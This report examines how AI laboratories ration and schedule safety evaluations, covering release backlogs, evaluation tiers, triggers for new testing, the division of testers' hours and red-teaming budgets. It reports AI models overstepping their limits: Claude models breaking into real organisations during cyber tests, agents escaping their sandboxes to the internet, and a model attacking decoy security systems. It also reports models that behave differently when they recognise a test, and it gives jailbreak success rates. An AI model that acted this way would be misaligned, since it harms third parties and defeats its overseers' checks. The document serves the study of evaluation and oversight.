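A pause in evaluation holds up every model at the release gate and leaves a backlog. If evaluators are normally busy 80% of the time, a two-week pause leaves about 1.6 weeks of work. They have only a fifth of their time spare, so they need about eight weeks to clear it. If they are normally busy half the time, the backlog from the same pause takes about two weeks to clear.

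### Anthropic's halt to cyber evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July led Anthropic to start reviewing records of its own cyber tests two days later. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations the day the review began, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered 141,006 test runs and found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The tests ran in an environment that belonged to Irregular, an outside evaluation partner, and that had internet access by mistake.

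A fault at one partner interrupted cyber testing across Anthropic. Internal tests resumed after a brief pause. External tests of pre-release models stopped for "several weeks" and had resumed by 31 August, according to Reuters. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring at the end of August.

Anthropic has not said that any team released late as a result. Its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, the day after it announced that external cyber testing had resumed. Those models may have been waiting for the external tests, or their evaluators may have finished before 23 July or relied on internal tests.

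The lack of a documented delay is weak evidence that none occurred. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own twelve days later, and a company that takes weeks to disclose a pause may never disclose which product was delayed as a result.

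### Tests and warnings that other teams can use

A team that delays the others may also produce evaluations they can use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new evaluations, which can also be run on later models.

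After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the cyber evaluation the agents had been running, and added decoy targets. The new test measures whether a model attacks the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The Astra team lost two weeks of some training because of the attack, but it also gained a test whose result helped to support Astra's release.

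OpenAI also tested Astra against jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) that testers had found in earlier rounds. Such tests can become outdated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might already have seen the answers. Its evaluators therefore built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

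Warnings can also help other companies. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April, and neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have taken much longer to look for them. It later built simulations of the attack from details OpenAI shared, and tested a deliberately misaligned model in them.

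Teams have too little reason to produce these benefits. Suppose the evaluators extended A's slot by a week to build a reusable test. The extra week would cost A $40 million and the two teams behind it a combined $39 million. If the test saved half a week on each later model, and those models had C's delay cost, the savings from seven models would be needed to recover the $79 million. A would receive none of that money, so it would prefer a quick check that nobody could reuse. This calculation omits the chance that the test exposes a dangerous fault in a later model, which could be worth far more than the time saved.

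### Is delay a loss?

All these sums treat delay as a loss that a laboratory should minimise. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Each week's later release costs a model team a sum that the company can estimate.
2. The company can add these sums together, because a dollar that B loses matters as much to it as a dollar that A loses.
3. Rearranging the tests or removing idle time changes when evaluators find a problem, but not whether they find it.
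4. Nobody outside the company gains from a later release.

If all four are true, the best schedule is the one with the lowest total delay cost.

The first two are reasonable within a single company if teams report their costs honestly. The third is true of the two weeks that A's evaluators spent waiting for a checkpoint, but not of OpenAI's September pause, when OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape and reach the internet, and engineers fixed these before training resumed. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

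OpenAI might have found the same flaws without a pause by running the agents while training continued, but the models in training would then have been behind defences that could fail. Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that the pause was worthwhile. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in a separate review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

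The fourth premise is the weakest, because a team's lost revenue differs from society's loss. If a customer buys an equally good model from a competitor, the first company loses a sale but the customer still gets a model. If the customer waits, some of the revenue arrives later. Society loses the benefits people go without during the delay, but gains if the delay prevents harm.

Suppose, with invented figures again, that a week's delay costs A $40 million. Of that, $30 million goes to equally good competitors, and the public loses the other $10 million because some customers go without. If A spends the week on extra testing that lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points, the expected benefit is $20 million, so the public is $10 million better off. If A spends the week waiting and nobody learns anything, the public is $10 million worse off.

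OpenAI's leaders seem to accept part of this distinction. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman acknowledged in a post that the September pause had been a competitive disadvantage. They proposed common safety standards so that developers who put safety first would not fall behind. If every company had to wait, customers would have fewer alternatives, so each company would lose less from a pause of the same length.

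Delay can also harm the public. Defenders could use a model like Astra to find and fix software flaws before criminals exploit them, and some customers may switch to a developer that tests less. These harms are worth counting, but a model team's lost revenue is a poor measure of them.

How a laboratory uses a delay matters more than how long the delay lasts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this point about the summer's pauses to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. He welcomed the pauses but wanted companies to use the extra time for serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing. He also objected to "ad hoc decisions to slow down" and asked for predictable pacing that outsiders could verify. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* partly addresses this request by arguing that developers should have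 to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

A congested queue delays models according to their place in line, whatever their risk. If team A is late, team B's small model could wait six weeks without anyone examining it, while a dangerous model at the front would not wait at all. People who want slower and safer releases would do better to ask for deeper tests of risky models than to defend the queue. But they do have one good reason to worry about shortening it. If faster scheduling lets a laboratory release twice as many models, and each brings some risk that testing misses, the public could end up worse off even though every model received the same tests as before.

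## Which models get a full evaluation and which a lighter one

A laboratory with a fixed number of evaluators can test its riskiest models more deeply only if it tests others less. It can do this by sorting models into evaluation tiers, which set how much testing each model receives. A quick first test or a stated trigger determines a model's tier, and only models in the top tier take up much expert time.

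Suppose a laboratory releases ten models a year and a full evaluation of each takes 20 days of its biologists' time. Evaluating all ten in full would take 200 days. If an automated test can clear seven of them, the biologists need only 60 days for the other three.

The saving depends on how many models the cheap test can clear. A strict passing score sends harmless models to the biologists, but a lenient one might let a dangerous model skip their review. As models improve, fewer will pass wherever the passing score is set, until the laboratory is paying for both tests on all ten. Anthropic's cyber testing was close to that point in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 saturated all the company's cyber tests.

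### OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk, and the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of threat.

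OpenAI first decides whether the policy covers a release, which depends on whether the release has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. The policy covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally and any agent that substantially extends the frontier, even if only employees will use it. It covers incremental updates and distilled models, which are usually smaller models trained on a larger one's output, only if their capabilities have increased by an unexpectedly large amount. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, settles unclear cases.

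Every covered model then goes through a set of automated tests. OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The advisory group reads the results and can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may include red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies and tests by outside assessors. If every score is below the level OpenAI chose, the group can stop there, and the evaluation takes almost no expert time.

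Astra went through a similar sequence in the summer of 2026. After announcing in August that it could not rule out the Critical level, OpenAI kept testing and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement, OpenAI concluded from the additional evaluations that Astra had reached the Critical level.

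The exemption for updates is circular. OpenAI can only discover an unexpected increase in an update's capabilities by testing it, but the framework requires the automated tests only for models it already covers. Those tests need few human hours, so OpenAI could fix this by running them on every update.

The framework also ordinarily exempts models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a parent below the High threshold from further safety measures. The exemption matters less now that OpenAI's main models are above that threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models released together in November, Astra and Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement. Sharing one card can save writing, but OpenAI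 still needed a separate finding for each model.

OpenAI wrote the tiers for a period of more frequent releases, in which automated tests would do most of the evaluation and periodic deep dives would check them. It had no Critical model at the time, and the 2025 framework required it to halt further development if a model reached that level, until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI therefore had little reason to plan for several such models competing for experts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The company still used the framework's thresholds to classify the GPT-6.2 models in November.

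### A new review when access widens

In November 2026 OpenAI described two safety reviews for different dangers, one before employees can use a model and one before the public can. During research OpenAI can't rely on the model's good behaviour, so it depends mainly on containment. Once employees can use the model, they can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, company code and internal infrastructure, as IT之家 notes, and OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. A test showing that the model could not escape its sandbox is weak evidence of what it would do with a staff member's permissions.

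This helps with rationing because an experimental model that never leaves research uses no time at the later reviews. But a successful model has to pass two of them, and a small update may need the same reviewers as a large one unless they can reuse earlier findings.

### When a developer can rely on earlier results

Developers' safety policies generally specify when to evaluate models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* cites testing before deployment, during training and after deployment as examples. The policies differ more in what makes a developer run a new evaluation instead of relying on its last results.

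Anthropic used to have a numerical trigger for full evaluations. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment.

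Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and moved part of the work into Risk Reports, which cover its models together. It planned to publish one every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it has to explain how that model changes the analysis. At Anthropic's 2026 pace of a release every six weeks or less, one report could serve two to five releases. This saves the evaluators from rebuilding the whole argument each time, but the latest report may be older than the model it is used for.

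Google DeepMind has also timed evaluations by accumulated progress. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, it aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its evaluators set the alert score on early-warning tests low enough to leave time before a model reaches a dangerous level. The September 2025 version requires a risk assessment when a new frontier model is first released externally. Later versions of the same model need another only if the company judges that they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

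The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has a more detailed exemption for models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been assessed. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause a serious risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also know of no change in the new model's design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that would increase the risk. A model that qualifies can go without the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise calls for.

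The Code requires that a reference model either was on the market before the Code came out or has completed the full risk assessment itself. This makes it harder for a developer to justify a light test of a fifth model by comparing it with a fourth that also had only a light test. The allowance for models that predate the Code is a weaker safeguard, since some of them had much less testing than the Code now requires.

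### Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5

Anthropic released its leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September 2026 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days later. The two releases show which evaluation work Anthropic repeated and which it carried over.

| Part of the evaluation | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated audit of behaviour | Repeated and broadened | Repeated, in about 1,850 scenarios |
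| Cyber capability | Tested again and compared with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 | Judged comparable to Opus 5 |
| Cyber safeguards | Same policy as Opus 5, with a wider safety margin | New for a Sonnet model, adapted from those on stronger models |
| Biological safeguards | Carried over from Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Carried over from Sonnet 5 |
| Risk of catastrophic misalignment | Conclusion carried over from the August Risk Report | Audit results compared with Sonnet 5 |

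Opus 5.5 got a good deal of new testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit that tested the model in thousands of simulated scenarios, including newly added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents. Two outside assessors, METR and Frontier Design, also tested the model before release.

METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to study whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research. One task was a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR called its evaluation preliminary and did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

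But some of the main conclusions about Opus 5.5 relied on earlier models. Anthropic found that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and had several of the same weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic still had to run the biological tests on Opus 5.5 to show that it shared those weaknesses.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), the model has the same biology safeguards as Sonnet 5, but its stronger cyber skills required protections no earlier Sonnet had. Help Net Security's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 gets faster without a price hike* (2026) reports that higher-risk cyber requests go to the weaker Sonnet 5 instead. So Anthropic put the model in a stricter class for cyber risk but not for biology. Classifying each risk separately uses expert time better than giving the whole model a single label, because a release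 may need a lot of work from cyber specialists and little from biologists.

It's harder to find a test that Anthropic shortened. The 1,850 scenarios for Sonnet and the "thousands" for Opus may be the same set described differently. Help Net Security's short article mentions no outside assessor for Sonnet 5.5, but it could easily have left one out, and Anthropic had given Sonnet 5 external testing.

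### Small updates that add up

Suppose a laboratory requires a full evaluation whenever a model's score on a capability measure rises by 20%, and a team releases ten updates that each raise the score by 5%. If evaluators compare each update with the previous one, none triggers a full evaluation, although the last model scores 63% higher than the original. If they compare each update with the last fully evaluated model, the fourth update triggers one.

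The remedy is a cumulative trigger, which counts all the change since the last full evaluation. Anthropic's old fourfold rule and Google DeepMind's sixfold rule both worked this way. Those policies also set time limits, which helped because a benchmark can miss a change that matters. The EU rules have a time limit too. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's policy for complying with EU and Californian law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. For its most capable models, OpenAI has to consider at least every six months whether its reports to regulators need updating.

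Anthropic's recent releases show how comparisons with earlier models can drift. *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the Opus 5 system card, describes the reasoning. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having crossed every threshold that earlier models had crossed. Where Mythos had not crossed a threshold, Anthropic found Opus 5 about as capable and concluded that it had not crossed it either. Mowshowitz thought this sensible, but he disliked Anthropic's reliance on impressions to judge autonomy, where the tests were saturated. He also noticed that Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5 in virology, and asked why Fable 5 needed stricter biology filters if Opus 5 didn't.

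Two months later Opus 5.5 did get Fable's expanded biological safeguards. Its AI research skills were "at or slightly above" those of Mythos 5.1, and it equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation Anthropic reported. When a new model is slightly more capable than its reference model, a developer can't conclude that it is safely below a threshold just because the reference was, at least not for many generations in a row. Anthropic did have other evidence for AI research, including METR's findings and internal measures that showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI.

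Comparisons between generations also depend on the tests measuring the same thing each time. *How we measure alignment* says that OpenAI repeats fixed tests on successive models to find regressions, but that newer models are better at recognising artificial situations. In OpenAI's study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more in real use than in similar tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more useful for ranking models than for measuring how often any one of them would misbehave.

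A ranking can show that the new model is no worse than the old one, but not that either is safe enough, which is a problem for inherited findings. If evaluators misjudged the original reference model, the error carries over to the assessment of every later model compared with it. A laboratory therefore needs an occasional full evaluation that assesses the danger directly, even when all the comparisons look reassuring.

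### Ordinary models with powerful tools

Tiers based on a model's size or place in the product range don't account for what the model can do with tools. Sonnet 5.5 would have been easy to misclassify this way, since it scored 70.6% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Sonnet 5 had scored only 10.3%. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved*, reports that Sonnet 5.5 also beat Anthropic's larger flagship model on an agentic coding test. A rule that gave every Sonnet a light cyber evaluation, though reasonable in June, would have been wrong in September.

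A model can need new testing even if the model itself hasn't changed. For example, a customer-service model that could only write text may later get permission to issue refunds, read private files and run code. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a significant change in how people can use an existing model is a reason for new testing if the earlier reports no longer apply. Evaluators are also supposed to use the best available scaffolds so that they test the model with good tools from the start, but they can't test it with tools that nobody has built yet.

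Extra computing power can have a similar effect. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.5-Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with far more computing power for each answer, and that OpenAI tests it separately only where it expects the difference to matter. He finds this acceptable in most cases. This approach avoids repeating many tests of tone or refusals, but it is riskier for hard cyber or biology tasks, where a model might succeed only after long reasoning.

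Microsoft's AI Red Team faces this problem across a much wider range of products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025) describes more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The team starts with what a system can do and where people will use it, then looks for ways to cause the harms that could result. The same language model is much more dangerous when it summarises patients' medical records than when it helps with creative writing. A small model may not need testing against attacks that work only on models able to understand complicated encoded instructions.

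The team also uses PyRIT, its open-source tool for automating attacks, to test more widely, and reserves people for work that needs subject expertise, cultural knowledge or emotional judgement. Microsoft's experience supports classifying the whole product, including its tools and users, instead of just the model. A laboratory can't use the paper to estimate how many dangerous products a lighter review would miss, because it describes only products the team tested, with no comparison group of products it skipped.

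Under a practical version of this rule, evaluators would record the tools, data and permissions they assumed when they tested a model. A team that wanted to add to that list would have to ask whether the old result still applied. Approving a calculator would take a minute, but unrestricted internet access might require a full cyber test.

### Teams that describe their own models

Tiers give a team a reason to make its model sound familiar. Team C could save a week of testing and $24 million this way, perhaps by describing an agent as a feature of an existing product. The team might sincerely believe that description, since people tend to judge their own work generously.

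OpenAI's advisory group can overrule a team in unclear cases, but only if somebody tells the group that a case is unclear. It would be safer for someone outside the model team to classify every model, including those that look routine. Checking the computing records, benchmark scores and list of tools might take a day, which is a small burden compared with the potential harm from a missed evaluation. The check is weaker for new training methods, and it depends on the person doing it not reporting to the model team's manager.

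Meta planned a form of self-classification on a much larger scale. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reported that the company intended to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for changes to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Previously, human reviewers had to approve these changes. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them.

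Former employees told NPR that product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that their employers judge them largely on launching products quickly. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still review new and complicated issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But NPR saw internal documents showing that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 the company cut jobs in its risk organisation, and press reports quoted an internal memo attributing the cuts to the move from manual reviews to more consistent automated ones.

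None of this shows that Meta's products became more dangerous. Most changes to a large app are probably low-risk, and a consistent automated check could catch things a tired reviewer would miss. The questionnaire is the weak point, because an AI system that relies on a team's answers can apply every rule correctly and still put the product in the wrong tier. Meta's privacy reviews also differ from tests for dangerous capabilities, where missing a single model could matter far more than missing a badly designed sharing feature.

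Laboratories could give full evaluations to a random sample of lightly tested models, a remedy similar to Meta's audits. Suppose a laboratory does this for one in five of them. If C understates its model's risk, it still escapes four times in five, for an average gain of $19.2 million. To make the understatement unprofitable, the laboratory would need a penalty that costs C at least $96 million, the equivalent of four weeks of delay, each time it is caught.

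Holding back C's product for four weeks as a punishment would also hurt the company. Automatically putting C's next few models in the full tier would hurt the company less, and although it takes C's time, it also produces useful tests. The laboratory should reserve this penalty for teams that left out something they knew. An honest team can be surprised by its own model, and if it expects punishment for every surprise, it may stop reporting surprises to the evaluators.

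Random evaluations also help to show whether the light tier is working, but a laboratory may have too few models to learn much. If it fully evaluates three light-tier models in a year and finds nothing wrong, as many as 63% of light-tier models could still be misclassified, at the 95% confidence level. A company that audited 300 product changes and found no mistakes could put the upper limit at about 1%, and Meta makes enough product changes to measure its error rate this way. A laboratory with a dozen releases a year would have to rely on the deterrent effect of random evaluations, and direct additional audits at the models whose teams' descriptions it has most reason to doubt.

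## Dividing testers' hours between models

Even after a laboratory sorts its models into tiers, several may need the same testers, who must then decide how many hours to spend on each. To prevent as much harm as possible, they should move hours to the models where another hour would prevent more expected harm, until the last hour spent on each model prevents the same amount.

Expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do, so a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage is an expected harm of $10 million. Because one kind of specialist can't do another's work, a laboratory would have to apply the rule separately to each kind.

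### Four hundred hours and two models

Suppose a group of testers has 400 hours to divide between a frontier model and a small model (all figures here are invented). Without testing, the expected harm is 90 units from the frontier model and 10 from the small one. Each hour of testing removes about 1% of a model's remaining harm, so the gains shrink as testers run out of easy faults. After h hours, the share of harm left is exp(−0.01h), which is 37% after 100 hours and 14% after 200.

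| Split | Hours on frontier model | Hours on small model | Harm left, frontier | Harm left, small | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 13.5 |
| Everything on the frontier model | 400 | 0 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 11.6 |
| In proportion to risk | 360 | 40 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Best | 310 | 90 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 8.1 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

To find the best split, note that one more hour always prevents about 1% of whatever harm is left. The last hours are therefore equally useful when both models have the same harm left. With a hours on the frontier model and b on the small one:

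90 exp(−0.01a) = 10 exp(−0.01b)

a − b = 100 ln 9 ≈ 220

Since a + b = 400, a is about 310 and b about 90.

The small model gets hours because the frontier model becomes safer as testing goes on. The first 220 hours should all go to the frontier model, bringing its expected harm down from 90 units to 10, the same as the small model's. After that, an hour is worth the same on either model, so the two models split the remaining 180 hours equally. If the testers had fewer than 220 hours in total, the small model would get none.

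Dividing hours in proportion to risk ignores the harm that earlier hours have already removed. By the 360th hour on the frontier model, another hour prevents only 0.025 units of harm, while on the small model it would prevent 0.067. In this example, an equal split does even worse and would need about 500 hours to prevent as much harm as the best split prevents in 400.

The example fixes the total at 400 hours. A laboratory that also counted losses from delay would stop testing a model when the loss from another hour's delay exceeded the harm that hour of testing was likely to prevent.

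### Wrong estimates and tests with a minimum length

Nobody knows these harms in advance, and a model team has reason to understate its own model's. If the testers have the two models backwards and the small one is the dangerous one, the 310/90 split leaves 37 units of harm instead of 8.1. An equal split leaves 13.5 units either way, so it leaves less harm on average if the chance of a mix-up is above roughly 19%.

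The testers can do better than either split by weighting each model's harm by the chance that they have mixed up the two models. If that chance is 20%, the frontier model's expected harm is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 units, and the small model's is 26. The best split is then about 252 hours for the frontier model and 148 for the small one, which leaves 11.9 units of harm on average. Allowing for a mix-up gives more hours to the model that looks safer, but still fewer than an equal split would.

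Smaller errors in the harm estimates do less damage, because the best split of hours depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the models' expected harms. If the small model's true expected harm is 30 units instead of 10, the 310/90 split leaves about 16 units of expected harm, compared with 14 under the best split. The estimates can therefore be rough as long as they don't misrank a dangerous model.

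The testers also need to know how quickly their work removes harm, which they can estimate from their own records. Suppose they found eight serious faults in the first 70 hours, four in the next 70 and two in the 70 after that. The number found halves every 70 hours, which is close to the 1% an hour in the example, and at that rate about two more faults remain. This estimate could be badly wrong if the hardest faults to find are also the most harmful, or if a new method of attack makes the count rise again.

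Some tests also have a minimum useful length. An uplift trial, for example, produces no results until the volunteers have finished their tasks. Suppose the small model's test prevents no harm below some minimum length and follows the same curve as before above it. If the minimum is 150 hours, the testers should give the small model exactly 150, which leaves 9.6 units of harm in total, compared with 11.6 if they skip the small model. If the minimum is 200 hours, they should skip it, because the test would take too many hours from the frontier model. The threshold is about 180 hours, so a fairly small change in a test's minimum length can determine whether a model gets a long test or none.

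Giving the small model no hours doesn't make it safe to release. Its 10 units would make up most of the remaining harm. The laboratory might hold the model back until testers are free, or run a cheaper automated test that has no such minimum.

### Random plans against an adversary

These calculations assume that nobody reacts to the testers' plan. But a criminal who learns that a laboratory barely tests its small models will try those first. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes planning evaluations as a Stackelberg security game, a mathematical model of a defender with too few guards to protect every target. The defender commits to a plan, usually a random one. The attacker knows how likely each target is to be guarded, but not where the guards will be on a given day, and picks the target that suits it best. The defender chooses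 the probabilities with that response in mind. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to schedule patrols.

For AI evaluation, Kim and colleagues treat fields of use, such as coding, medicine and law, as the targets. The guards are reviewers, who may be human experts or weaker AI models. Medical errors may be rarer than coding errors but do much more damage. The game determines how much reviewing each field gets, and the reviewers then use ordinary methods such as red-teaming.

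An invented example shows why the plan is random. One reviewer can check either medicine or coding before a release. An attack succeeds only in the field the reviewer skips, and does 30 units of harm in medicine or 10 in coding. If the reviewer always checks medicine, the attacker chooses coding and does 10 units. If the reviewer tosses a coin, the attacker chooses medicine and does 15 on average. The reviewer does best by checking medicine 75% of the time, which limits the expected harm to 7.5 units whichever field the attacker chooses (0.25 × 30 in medicine, 0.75 × 10 in coding).

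Randomizing the checks helps here only because an adversary is looking for gaps in them. If failures happened by chance and were equally likely in both fields, the reviewer should check medicine every time. Kim and colleagues also use the adversary to represent uncertainty about where failures will occur. This means planning for the worst case, which is cautious but wasteful when evaluators have a good idea of where a model is weak.

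They report no experiment, so nobody knows whether such a plan would catch more failures than an experienced manager would. They also list unsolved problems. Rare catastrophes are hard to quantify, human and AI reviewers make different kinds of mistakes, many tasks combine several fields, and there is little data on how real attackers choose.

To use the game to divide testers' hours between models, a laboratory would have to treat models, rather than fields of use, as the targets. The mathematics fits an outside attacker who picks the least-tested model after release quite well, but a model team that understates its risk is a poor fit because it wants an early release and gains nothing from harm. Since the defender's loss is not the team's gain, the laboratory would need separate figures for each. It would also face several teams at once instead of a single attacker, and the teams would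 have to believe that managers wouldn't abandon the random plan for an important launch.

The earlier calculation for team C is a simple version of such a plan. If a team that understates its model's risk saves s weeks when it escapes a random full evaluation and loses L weeks when it gets one, the chance of getting one has to be at least s / (s + L) to deter it. For C, which would save one week or lose four, that is one in five. If C could save two weeks, it would be one in three. If every week costs a team the same amount of money, that amount cancels out and the laboratory doesn't need to know it. This rate is only enough to deter teams from understating risk, so the laboratory should test a model more often if an honest mistake about it could be disastrous.

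### Choosing where to spend a red-teaming budget

All these plans depend on predicting where testers will find the most problems in their next hour. Researchers have tested such predictions in automated red-teaming, where a program makes the attempts and the budget is computing power or a number of tries. Their experiments divide attempts within a test of one model, so they can help assess the predictions but not how to treat competing teams.

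A model can pass a test of a thousand queries and still fail in use, when the public sends billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each test query would produce an unwanted response, even if it had not done so yet. They then used the riskiest queries in a small sample to forecast how risky the riskiest queries would be in a much larger one. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

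They then used the forecasts to choose how to spend a fixed computing budget. A model that used little computing could write many test queries, or a better model that used 10 to 100 times as much per query could write fewer. With the computing needed for 50,000 queries from the first model, for example, a red-teamer might get 5,000 from the second. After a trial of 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, they used the forecasts to predict which one would find the riskiest query.

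The forecast picked the correct option in 63% of 223 settings. Always choosing the option that won more often would have been right in 54%, and a coin toss in 50%. The forecast was right 79% of the time when the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, which is when a mistake mattered most. The gain is modest, though, and trial queries cost money too. In some settings, the trial of the expensive model could have used as much computing power as the main run.

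Jones and colleagues also assumed that people would send the same sort of queries after release as evaluators sent before it. This assumption is weakest for the misuse that evaluators worry about most, because attackers adapt.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares four ways of ordering attacks from a library of 30 known ones, with at most five attempts at each harmful request. The simplest ranked attacks by their success on an earlier set of requests. The others added an AI model's advice, results from the current test, or both.

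The simple ranking produced most of the improvement. On OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it succeeded within five attempts on 77% of requests, compared with 19% for a random order. Adding the other two kinds of information raised the rate only to about 80%. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an easier target, all four methods reached 99%.

Past results helped much less once the researchers put a safety filter, LlamaGuard, in front of GPT-5.2. The simple ranking then succeeded on only 19% of requests, while the method that also used advice and new results succeeded on 35%. This suggests that results from the last model are a good guide to where testers should start on the next one, unless the safeguards have changed. If they have, testers should be quick to abandon the old order.

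The savings are less clear than the success rates. On GPT-5.2 without a filter, the full method cut the attacks' token use from about 3,500 to 2,400 per request, but the AI model giving advice used nearly 12,000. Roughly 90% of that model's input was cached, which usually makes it cheaper. Even so, a tester who mainly wanted to save money might prefer the simple ranking. The experiment also used no human experts, whose hours are the hardest for a laboratory to buy.

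### Does less review time lead to worse decisions?

The harm curve in the 400-hour example assumes that more harm remains after shorter tests. This is very plausible, but the public evidence on AI mainly shows that some testing windows have been short. It shows very little about what longer ones would have found. Two American agencies have longer records of making many decisions under time limits, with results that become visible years later.

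Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs to deadlines in return for fees from drug companies, which help pay for its staff. It has six months to review a drug that meets an urgent medical need and, since 1997, ten months for most others. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The study found severe safety problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the rest.

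The FDA challenged their data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reports that Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five "black box" warnings, severe warnings that the study counted as safety problems, but said the agency's own records had also missed many. In the corrected data for 1993 to 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near their deadlines had safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. Those are only about 13 and 11 drugs, so counting a few of them differently can change the result a good deal.

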